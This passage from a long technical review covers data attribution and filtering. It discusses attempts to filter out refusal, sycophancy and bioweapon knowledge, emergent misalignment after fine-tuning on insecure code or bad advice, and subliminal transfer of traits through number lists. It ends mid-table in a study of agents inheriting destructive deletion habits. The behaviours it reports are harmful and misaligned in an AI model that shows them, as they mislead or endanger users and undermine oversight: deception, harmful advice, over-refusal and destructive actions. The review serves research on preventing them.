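| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten to comply | Top-ranked | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
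| Weight doubled | Top-ranked | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Deleted | Top-ranked | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |

Rewriting the top-ranked examples to refuse made the model somewhat safer on harmful requests but halved its XSTest score, from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues interpret this as over-refusal. They suspect that their target questions covered too many kinds of harm, so the attribution scores reflected refusal in general.

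That explanation is plausible, but rewriting the same examples to comply also lowered the XSTest score, to 0.252, even though it should have made the model refuse less. The compliance templates contain a promise to help but no substantive answer, so the model may have learned to give empty replies. Rewriting toward refusal raised the score on WildJailbreak's harmless requests from 0.644 to 0.764, although over-refusal should have lowered it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the XSTest drop reflects extra refusals. Still, rewriting top-ranked examples clearly changed the XSTest score far more than rewriting random ones did.

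Reweighting also failed in the safety experiments. Doubling the weight of the top-ranked examples, which should have strengthened refusal, slightly lowered the HarmBench score, while doubling the weight of the bottom-ranked examples raised it to 0.863.

### Trying to filter out broad behaviours

Rosser and Lee had already found that removing the top 10% of examples usually had no more effect than removing examples at random. Removing 25% was hardly more effective. They fine-tuned only a small adapter for OLMo 3 7B, on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the full dataset.

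One of the seven target behaviours was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the training documents combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". A filter that removes 10% of the data could remove all of these documents, since it removes about 50 times as many. Yet removing the 10% that each method ranked highest never made the model less likely to validate feelings.

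The researchers then trained on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the seven behaviours still appeared, including a liberal lean and presenting both sides of an issue. Bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full mixture. Refusal, the only behaviour that filtering could reduce, did not increase. When they added the documents with the highest refusal scores to the coding data, refusal returned.

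Rosser and Lee suggest that OLMo had learned most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, as parts of various assistant personas, and that almost any assistant data brings them out. OLMo 3's mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, already included conversations and reasoning examples. Kyle O'Brien of the safety lab Geodesic Research commented that much of this data resembles the later fine-tuning mix.

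To test the idea, they made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay," as an assistant model often does. This moved most behaviours toward their levels after fine-tuning, though a gap remained for bold formatting and validating feelings, and refusal did not increase. They also repeated the filtering from a checkpoint without mid-training. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but still less well than they expected.

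Some readers disputed parts of the post. One called its title, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mildly misleading because it could suggest that the finding covers pretraining data. One of the researchers agreed in reply that the finding doesn't. The reader still welcomed experimental support for what was already "street knowledge".

Another reader questioned the experiment in which Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from training documents and found that the model used bold just as often. The reader said they had removed the markers only from the coding data, and that a quick replication with Claude suggested that removing them from the right data does help. In the replication, the base model used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader warned that the replication might have subtle errors and may have used different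 questions. Until someone repeats the experiment with the same questions, the original result is weak evidence that editing data can't remove a formatting habit.

### Filtering when every example is bad

Paulo and colleagues had more success using influence scores to filter a dataset of 5,900 pieces of harmful career advice. Removing the highest-scoring 20% lowered the misalignment rate by about five points, and removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it by almost ten. Removing the 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful raised the rate by only about two points.

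The lowest-scoring examples give advice that is poor but not absurd. One recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for advanced training. Among the highest-scoring examples, one tells a user to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The low-scoring examples seem to dilute the effect of the high-scoring ones, although training on the low-scoring examples alone still produced a misaligned model.

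Choosing which examples to keep had larger effects than choosing which to remove. A model trained on one 5% subset of the bad advice could reach a misalignment rate of 60%, while another gave only 20%. The researchers also split each dataset into ten equal parts by influence score and trained a model on each. For career advice, the top part produced a rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the bottom part about 20 points below. The rate generally fell from the highest-scoring part to the lowest, so the scores were informative across the whole dataset, not just at its extremes.

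Paulo and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The results barely changed when they repeated the remaining examples so that every model trained for the same number of steps. Ranking examples by length or loss predicted little. They also had a language model rate the advice for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence. Both ratings correlated moderately with influence, but choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

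The scores were less successful at separating broad misalignment from the narrow skill of giving bad career advice. Training on the 20% of examples with the lowest scores also reduced bad answers to career questions, from about 95% to just under 80%. So these examples caused less broad misalignment partly because the model learned less from them overall.

### When filtering works

Filtering is easiest when the remaining data teaches the opposite of the target. Paulo and colleagues also trained on a mixture of half good and half bad career advice. Training on the 20% with the lowest influence scores produced no misalignment, because nearly all of it was good advice. When all the advice was bad, training on the lowest-scoring 20% still produced a misaligned model. The datasets that Kowal and colleagues filtered with Concept Influence were also half benign. Filtering with a language-model judge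 eliminated misalignment for Rosser and Lee, whose mixture of financial advice and ordinary chat was half benign too.

Those successes also involved removing far more of the relevant data. In the financial mixture, the researchers deleted half of the dataset, which was enough to remove all the bad advice. Luo and colleagues deleted at most 5% of theirs. If other examples can teach the same behaviour, deleting 5% may do almost nothing even when the ranking is accurate. A filter would have to catch nearly all the examples that can teach the behaviour, and when coding problems alone can bring it out, those examples could make up most of the dataset.

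The model's behaviour before fine-tuning also matters. Before fine-tuning on bad advice, OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time, so its misalignment came from the new data and filtering that data could reduce it. Many of the behaviours Rosser and Lee studied were already at least partly present in the model. A developer who wants to filter sycophancy out of a fine-tuning set could first measure it in the earlier checkpoint, using a prompt that makes the model act as an assistant. If the model is already sycophantic, the responsible examples may be in a dataset that the attribution method never searched.

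A useless filter can look effective if it isn't compared with removing random examples. As Rosser and Lee removed more of the examples that a language-model judge linked to presenting both sides of an issue, the behaviour declined, but it declined just as much when they removed random examples.

The number of training runs and test answers limits how small an effect an experiment can detect. Paulo and colleagues averaged 12 training runs per condition and scored 440 answers from each model, enough to make a five-point change credible. Rosser and Lee used 100 questions per behaviour. If each answer counts as a yes or a no and the rate is near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about seven points, not counting variation between training runs. Their results are good evidence against a large benefit from filtering those behaviours, but the experiment could easily have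 missed a five-point benefit.

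## Filtering by subject matter instead of by influence score

A developer can also choose which data to remove by subject. A subject filter is a keyword rule or a classifier that finds text about a topic without estimating how much that text affects the model. Filtering usually takes far less computation than attribution, so influence scores are worth computing only if they work better.

Subject filters also provide a baseline for attribution. When a concept is easy to recognize in text, a filter can remove nearly all the text that states it. Researchers can then train a model on the rest and check how much of the concept it still learns and what else it loses. To improve on the filter, an influence score would have to identify text that teaches the concept but that the filter misses, or spare text that the filter removes needlessly.

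### A keyword list for biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. To build the filter, they had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the subject, then kept 6,178 that are much rarer in other biology papers. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. It flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text.

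The strong version of the filter removes every flagged document. The weak version also does this in the main stage, but in the final stage it passes the flagged documents to a classifier, which lowers the share removed there to 5.0%. Even with the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

The keyword list removes far more than its target. On a test set in which about a third of the documents were relevant, it caught 98% of them, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share is probably much lower in ordinary web text. When O'Brien and colleagues also ran the classifier on the main-stage documents, with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.9% of them.

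WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, measures the effect and serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a second version, the model doesn't see the options together, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Guessing scores 25% on both versions. MMLU is a broad exam of general knowledge, and the last column averages the MMLU score with scores on three tests of common sense and reading.

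| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when the options were shown. Some of that remaining lead may be skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues had dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer without seeing the question, but they kept any question that at least one of the three got wrong.

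The filtered models might also have scored lower because the filter removed exam-like text. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them remained.

The general scores hardly fell. The weak filter seems to have raised them, but nearly all of that rise comes from one reading test. On that test, the unfiltered model's score differs by almost five points between two of the paper's evaluations. With one model per filter, small differences mean little. O'Brien and colleagues also helped the weak filter's scores by replacing what it removed with scientific documents that the classifier had cleared. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post calls it surprising that removing about a tenth of the data did so little harm, and concludes that filtering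 too little is the more common worry.

### Whether the knowledge is really missing

A model can fail a test on material it has learned, so O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 300 million tokens of papers from the field WMDP-Bio covers. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning.

For comparison, they took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a later round of training that scrambles a model's activations on chosen subjects. Its scores returned to about the original level after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. Circuit breaking presumably left the knowledge in the model, and fine-tuning restored access to it, whereas the filtered models had never learned most of it.

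The filtered models could still understand the subject. When the prompt included the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. This limits the filter's use in preventing misuse, since a model with a search tool could look up the missing facts. But it is an encouraging result for isolation, because the filter removed stored facts and left the ability to read about biology.

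### Narrow and broad filters

O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering pretraining data, but that none has given precise details of what it removed and how it evaluated the result. At about the same time, Anthropic's alignment researchers published one of the fuller accounts, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). To remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they scored every document with a small fine-tuned classifier, discarded those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents.

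Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's lead over random guessing. Scores on MMLU, prose and code did not drop significantly. When the threshold was set to remove more data, the main losses were in ordinary chemistry and biology.

An Anthropic employee who works on misuse later gave a less favourable account. He wrote that removing only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do. Broader filtering, he wrote, had mixed results, and making it work would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools.

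He gave no figures, so it is hard to say how far this conflicts with the 2025 report. It may not conflict much, because a drop of 2.9 points, a third of the model's lead, could also be described as a small effect.

It is harder to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where a broad filter removed much more of the knowledge with little apparent loss of other abilities. The tests may explain the difference. A model that scores 45% on MMLU has little advanced biology to lose, so the exam can't show what a research biologist would miss in a stronger model. The loss that the Anthropic employee describes would appear mainly in models much more capable than the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained.

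Chen, Tucker and colleagues also found that the classifier best at recognising the subject was not the best filter. On synthetic test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what to flag scored 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.94 for the small classifier. But when they added Sonnet to the small classifier as a second step, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the synthetic documents were too unlike real web pages. They suggest that future work could use influence functions to find the documents that contribute most to dangerous abilities, regardless of how a classifier labels them.

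### Cutting tokens instead of documents

A broad filter removes unrelated text partly because it discards whole documents. If an article about hydroponic farming mentions food poisoning in one sentence, a filter for medical text has to either keep that sentence or remove the article. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

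One study tested filters that remove only the relevant tokens, with medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the closest knowledge to keep. A small classifier labels each token by its context. During training, the model either sees the medical tokens without learning to predict them or sees a placeholder instead.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters after removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens from the training data. When token filtering and document filtering did the same damage to medical knowledge, measured by the loss on medical papers, token filtering did less damage to biology knowledge. Both filters had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token filtering was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation, while the model with document filtering was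 as bad as one trained with about a 30th.

Those multiples exaggerate how fast the effect grows. Each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the last, so the same gap in loss corresponds to a larger multiple in a larger model.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the comparison with fixed filters on models of four sizes. Their document filter removed the most medical documents until they made up 20% of the tokens. It caught 99% of medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. Their token filter hid 15% of the tokens, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with no filtering:

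| Parameters | Medicine, documents removed | Biology, documents removed | Medicine, tokens hidden | Biology, tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Token filtering did about twice as much damage to medicine as document filtering, but also about twice as much to biology. At every size, both filters damaged medicine three or four times as much as biology, so by that measure token filtering was no more precise. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the filters at equal damage to medicine. The document filter had already removed nearly every medical document, so going further would have meant deleting documents on other subjects to remove a few medical sentences.

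Model size made a modest difference. Between 113 and 521 million parameters, the extra damage to medicine from hiding tokens grew from 1.00 to 1.24, while the extra damage to biology stayed at about 0.3. The larger gaps at 1,030 million can't be attributed to size alone, because Glarou and Jaggi also hid more tokens there. They trained each model only once, so even the smaller trend could be partly chance.

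Their fine-tuning results look much worse for filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*. At 521 million parameters, the model with document filtering needed only 120,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. But its loss on medical exam questions did not improve and was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's. It seems to have learned how medical papers are written but very little medicine. A developer who checks a filter only by the loss on similar text could easily conclude that the medical knowledge had come back.

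Glarou and Jaggi mainly propose using some of the removed documents as negative examples. Every 50 training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting those documents. In the largest model, this raised the loss by 4.09 on medicine and 0.59 on biology, separating the two subjects much better than either filter did. Like rewriting replies, this method trains the model against the concept, which deletion alone doesn't do.

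### A language model that chooses what to drop

Medical text is easy to recognise, but a classifier for sycophancy has to judge how an example might affect a model. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to predict, before any training, whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a behaviour such as deception or sycophancy.

A language model samples the dataset, reports any bad patterns and scores how strongly they push toward each behaviour. A simple formula combines those scores with how often the behaviour emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the model being fine-tuned already shows it. On new datasets and stronger models, the forecasts scored 0.801 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The best language model asked directly for a forecast scored 0.653.

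To filter a dataset, a language model classifier uses the forecast and its reasoning to read each example and drop those that show a predicted behaviour. This is repeated until the forecast risk is no higher than for harmless data. On a mixture of harmless answers, sycophantic business advice and deliberately poor coding help, the classifier found more of the bad examples with the forecast than without it. Part of the improvement came from catching the poor coding help, which the classifier had tended to miss.

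They then filtered 1,000 conversations from the public dataset UltraChat, all of which had passed content moderation. They compared the result with three baselines: the full dataset, a random half of it, and the data selected by the same kind of classifier without forecasts. After fine-tuning four models on each version, they measured how much more often the models chose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast-based filter gave the smallest increase for all four models, although it tied with the classifier without forecasts on one.

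The random half gave the largest increase for three of the four models, so the amount of data clearly matters. A random 50% may therefore be an unfair control for a filter that removes a different share. When Chen, Lee and colleagues randomly deleted as many examples as their filter had, the results were mixed. The filter's advantage was also unclear in longer conversations run by an automated auditor, where concerning behaviour in GPT-4.1 rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, and the error bars overlapped.

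There is little evidence that this method can single out one trait. The formula relies almost entirely on one score, the dataset's strongest push toward any misbehaviour, so a forecast of sycophancy is largely a forecast of misbehaviour in general. The UltraChat results average over 15 behaviours, which would hide any difference between removing sycophancy and removing misbehaviour in general. None of the baselines used influence scores, but Chen, Lee and colleagues suggest using them to move from judging whole datasets to ranking individual examples.

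### Knowledge and traits

O'Brien and colleagues note that subject filters have worked less well for toxic text than for biology. In earlier experiments, models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the data, while a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge.

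A subject filter would also remove almost none of Rosser and Lee's coding problems, which brought out most of the behaviours they studied. Nor can it catch data that gives a model a trait but has no visible connection to that trait.

Knowledge can also come from indirect sources. O'Brien and colleagues added rewritten versions of the biology papers, full of false information, to the final stage of training. They expected this to make the filtered models even worse at WMDP-Bio, but it often raised their scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. A filter for true statements of dangerous facts would let such papers through.

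A reader of O'Brien's summary raised the broader objection that general science, engineering and even news stories may contain scattered facts from which a capable model could work out what the filter removed. Preventing that would mean removing most of physics and chemistry, or making the model worse at reasoning. Models with 6.9 billion parameters are probably too weak to settle the question.

Attribution might find some of those scattered pieces, as it found sentences that taught a grammatical rule without containing it. But deleting them would, like the broad filter, remove ordinary science that the developer wants the model to learn.

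For knowledge that appears explicitly in the text, a subject filter is therefore the better first choice. It needs no trained model, and in these experiments it removed much of the knowledge while only modestly harming knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Influence scores are more useful for a trait like sycophancy, because a filter for flattery would miss the cheerful persona dialogues.

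## Whether unrelated concepts can be separated

Before deleting cheerful persona dialogues because of their sycophancy scores, a developer should check how the deletion would affect the model's politeness. The influence function can estimate this effect, because the same formula works for both traits.

### When reweighting leaves a concept alone

Let f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub> be the target quantities for concepts A and B, and let g<sub>i</sub> be the loss gradient of training example z<sub>i</sub>. If the developer changes the weight of each example by a small amount δ<sub>i</sub>, the predicted change in B is

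$$\Delta f_B \approx \sum_i \delta_i\, \mathcal{I}_{f_B}(z_i) = -\,\nabla_\theta f_B^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i$$

The prediction for A is the same except for the target gradient. Each training gradient g<sub>i</sub> therefore enters the example's influence on every concept. Reweighting a single example leaves B unchanged only if

$$\nabla_\theta f_B^{\top} H^{-1} g_i = 0$$

which means that the two gradients are orthogonal under the inverse curvature matrix. If the developer reweights several examples, each can affect B as long as the effects cancel.

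Gradients that are orthogonal in the ordinary sense may not meet this condition. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5. If the training gradient is (1, 1) and the gradient of B is (1, −1), their ordinary dot product is zero. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 0.25 − 2 = −1.75. The example's influence score on B is the negative of this sum, 1.75.

A training example can influence both A and B even if they are independent of each other. If A depended only on the first parameter and B only on the second, this training example would still influence both. For example, a reply that praises the user and then explains how mortgages work could teach a model about both flattery and mortgages.

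In a network with billions of parameters, an influence of exactly zero on concept B would be a coincidence. In practice, the size of the influence matters, and so does whether other examples can offset it.

### Three examples and three concepts

Suppose a dataset has three training examples with the following invented scores, scaled so that deleting an example lowers each concept by its score:

| Training example | Concept A | Concept B | Concept C |
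|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

A developer who looks only at A would delete the first two examples, which lowers A by 7 and B by 3. A better plan is to cut the first example to a third of its weight and delete the other two. A then falls by 6.67, and B stays the same because deleting the third example raises B by 2, which offsets the loss from reducing the first.

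But this plan lowers C by 3. Removing data can't lower A while sparing both B and C. No example has a negative score on C, so removing any part of the second or third example lowers C. That leaves only the first, and removing part of it lowers B.

The developer can still leave B and C unchanged by raising the second example's weight by half, cutting the first's by two thirds and deleting the third. However, A then falls by only 2.17.

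To first order, then, separation is possible for the concepts the developer names, but protecting other concepts can limit how far A falls. If we measure reweighting by the square root of the summed squared weight changes, one unit can lower A by at most 5.1 when no other concept has to stay the same, 4.3 when B does, and 1.7 when both B and C do. With only three examples, protecting a fourth concept as well would normally make any change impossible. A real dataset has far more examples than a developer has concepts to protect, so some reweighting will usually lower A while keeping the protected concepts the same. For a given amount of reweighting, each added concept either reduces how far A can fall or leaves it unchanged.

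The plan also needs accurate scores for every concept. If the third example's true score on B were −1 instead of −2, B would fall by 1. Errors of that relative size are likely because most methods' scores correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. Deleting a whole group of examples is also a much larger change than the formula assumes. Finally, the plan doesn't protect any concept the developer didn't list.

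### Why one example influences many concepts

Concepts often rely on the same parts of a model, so changing a shared part for one concept changes it for the others too. Training text that strengthens one induction head also strengthens others, and a sentence that mentions only France can make "France" a likelier answer to many questions.

Neural networks also seem to represent more features than their layers have dimensions, which is called superposition. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually orthogonal directions, so any further features have to overlap with existing ones. For example, three features in two dimensions can point 120 degrees apart, so raising the activation along one by 1 lowers the activation along each of the others by 0.5.

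More training data can't remove this limit, because any change to the two-dimensional activation that keeps two of the three features unchanged also keeps the third unchanged. A large model has more freedom, because its parameters can change the activations differently for different inputs. The overlaps may also be small, and features that are rarely active together seldom interfere. But superposition is a reason to expect some shared influence even between concepts that are unrelated in meaning.

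*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) suggests that a model can spread one preference widely over the coordinates of its internal state. In one experiment, student models learned to match a biased teacher's internal state on only a random selection of coordinates. With 500 or more coordinates, the students picked up nearly all of the teacher's bias. The transfer largely disappeared only when they matched a single coordinate. If the preference were stored in a few coordinates of its own, the students would have picked up less of it from a random selection.

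Some training examples also affect almost everything a model does. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used an influence function to list the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places on these lists. On average, the model gave the correct labels of these images a probability of only 0.511. Many influential examples are outliers or mislabeled, so they produce large gradients that affect many predictions.

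RelatIF divides an example's influence by a measure of how much the example changes the model overall. One version is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{rel}}(z) = \frac{\mathcal{I}_f(z)}{\sqrt{g^{\top} F^{-1} g}}$$

where g is the example's gradient and F is the Fisher information matrix, which takes the place of the Hessian. For a fixed target, this ranks examples by the cosine of the angle between their gradients and the target gradient, measured under the inverse of F. A score of zero corresponds to the orthogonality condition. With relative scores, the lists contained about 26,400 different images, and the average probability rose to 0.928.

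For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues also retrained a simple digit classifier without the image's top-ranked training example. Deleting the examples chosen by RelatIF changed the model's parameters and its losses on the training set about a tenth as much as deleting those chosen by ordinary influence.

RelatIF penalises the total change in the model rather than the change in B, so this improvement isn't the same as sparing a particular concept. Like other scaled scores, RelatIF can also favour examples whose deletion would barely lower the target. The developer would then have to delete more examples, and their side effects could add up.

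### From bad advice to general misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow data changing a trait in unrelated contexts. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves or arguing for wiping out humanity. This didn't happen when the training prompts said the insecure code was for educational purposes. So the code alone can't explain the effect, which apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

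*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect with other subjects. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one of eight fields, including car maintenance, health and maths, made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers to the same questions did not.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misalignment.

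Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss on bad car advice, but that character also gives bad answers on other subjects. In the formula, the gradient of a piece of bad car advice therefore isn't orthogonal to the gradient of malicious text in general, even if they share no subject.

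An off-target effect can begin before the usual tests detect it. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

A single misalignment score can also hide which behaviours changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they divided the increase in the rate of bad answers by the largest increase possible. A rise from 50% to 70%, for example, counts as 0.4. The table shows the results for six of the models, averaged over datasets:

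| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

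Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increases. The deception figures look more dramatic than they are, because between 46% and 70% of the models' answers on that test already counted as deceptive before fine-tuning. Even a moderate rise therefore covers much of the remaining distance to 100%. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may simply be mistakes.

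The two newest models changed least. For Qwen3.8-27B, this may be because the small adapters that Domingues and colleagues trained cover little of its unusual architecture. They fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so their results don't measure variation between training runs.

Narrow data doesn't worsen all traits together. In Gemma-3-4B, deception rose a great deal while sycophancy hardly changed. A developer could easily miss such an effect. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers usually ask, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

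### Traits hidden in numbers

A reader can recognise insecure code or dangerous car advice as bad, but in subliminal learning, described by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025, the training data shows no sign of the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original procedure. They tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student, which is the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. In some cases, the student then says "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

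Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same parameters as their teacher. A simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by Δ, and the student learns to match the teacher's output on some text x by reducing the squared error. Let J<sub>x</sub> be the matrix that records how the output on x changes with each parameter. To first order, the two outputs differ by J<sub>x</sub>Δ, and a training step with learning rate η moves the student by ηJ<sub>x</sub><sup>⊤</sup>J<sub>x</sub>Δ. The part of that step that points toward the teacher is proportional to

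$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, whatever x is about, so a small step on the teacher's numbers moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. If the teacher's parameters encode a preference for cats, the student may acquire some of that preference.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the preference will show up in the student's answers, because Δ contains everything that distinguishes the teacher, and the cat preference may be a small part of it. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed. In the cat experiment only the instruction changes, so the theorem explains the result by analogy at best.

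In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the cat experiment better. An instruction shifts the teacher's activations much as adding a steering vector would, and a student trained on the teacher's output learns the same shift. When they steered teachers with various vectors, the student always learned the vector, even when its answers showed no sign of the trait. As with the toxic persona, the internal change was more reliable than the change in behaviour.

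A student model doesn't always pick up the same trait as its teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) gave teachers different favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how much the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers rose. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite.

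The favourite came first in only a quarter of the 900 tests, but chance would give one in thirty. Zhao and Zhong also found that similar traits, such as colours of related hues, affected one another more than dissimilar traits did. As training progressed, broad shifts shared by similar traits gave way to more specific ones.

They could partly predict the pattern. They took the shift that an instruction caused in the teacher's activations, added it to the untrained student's activations and recorded which answers became more likely. The results correlated with the actual transfer at 0.35 to 0.81, depending on the kind of trait and training. A developer who suspects a particular trait could use such a test to choose which related traits to measure.

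Subliminal effects don't require specially written data either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studies a method called logit-linear selection, which picks examples from an existing preference dataset. Each pair has a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. The method gives a teacher model a biasing instruction s and scores the pair by

$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+\mid x,s)}{p(y^-\mid x,s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p(y^-\mid x)}$$

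The score is high if the instruction makes the teacher favour the preferred reply more than it otherwise would. Even without the instruction, training on the highest-scoring pairs strengthens the trait more than training on random pairs. Unlike the number lists, the selected pairs also affect students based on different models. Selecting pairs this way is a form of filtering, so a developer who filters a dataset for one purpose could in principle strengthen an unrelated trait by accident.

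### An auditor that found almost nothing

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether filtering training data can stop an unsafe habit from passing from one AI agent to another. They fine-tuned a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks where the right answer was to delete something, such as a spam account. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, such as generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "wipe" or "purge", or named a destructive tool, and trained a student model on the rest.

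They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could choose a destructive action or a reversible one. In another version, the student could investigate first and its actions took effect. For comparison, they trained students on plans from two other teachers, one trained on random harmless tasks and the other on the original 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of deletions.

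| Model | First action destructive, plan only | First action destructive, with investigation | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
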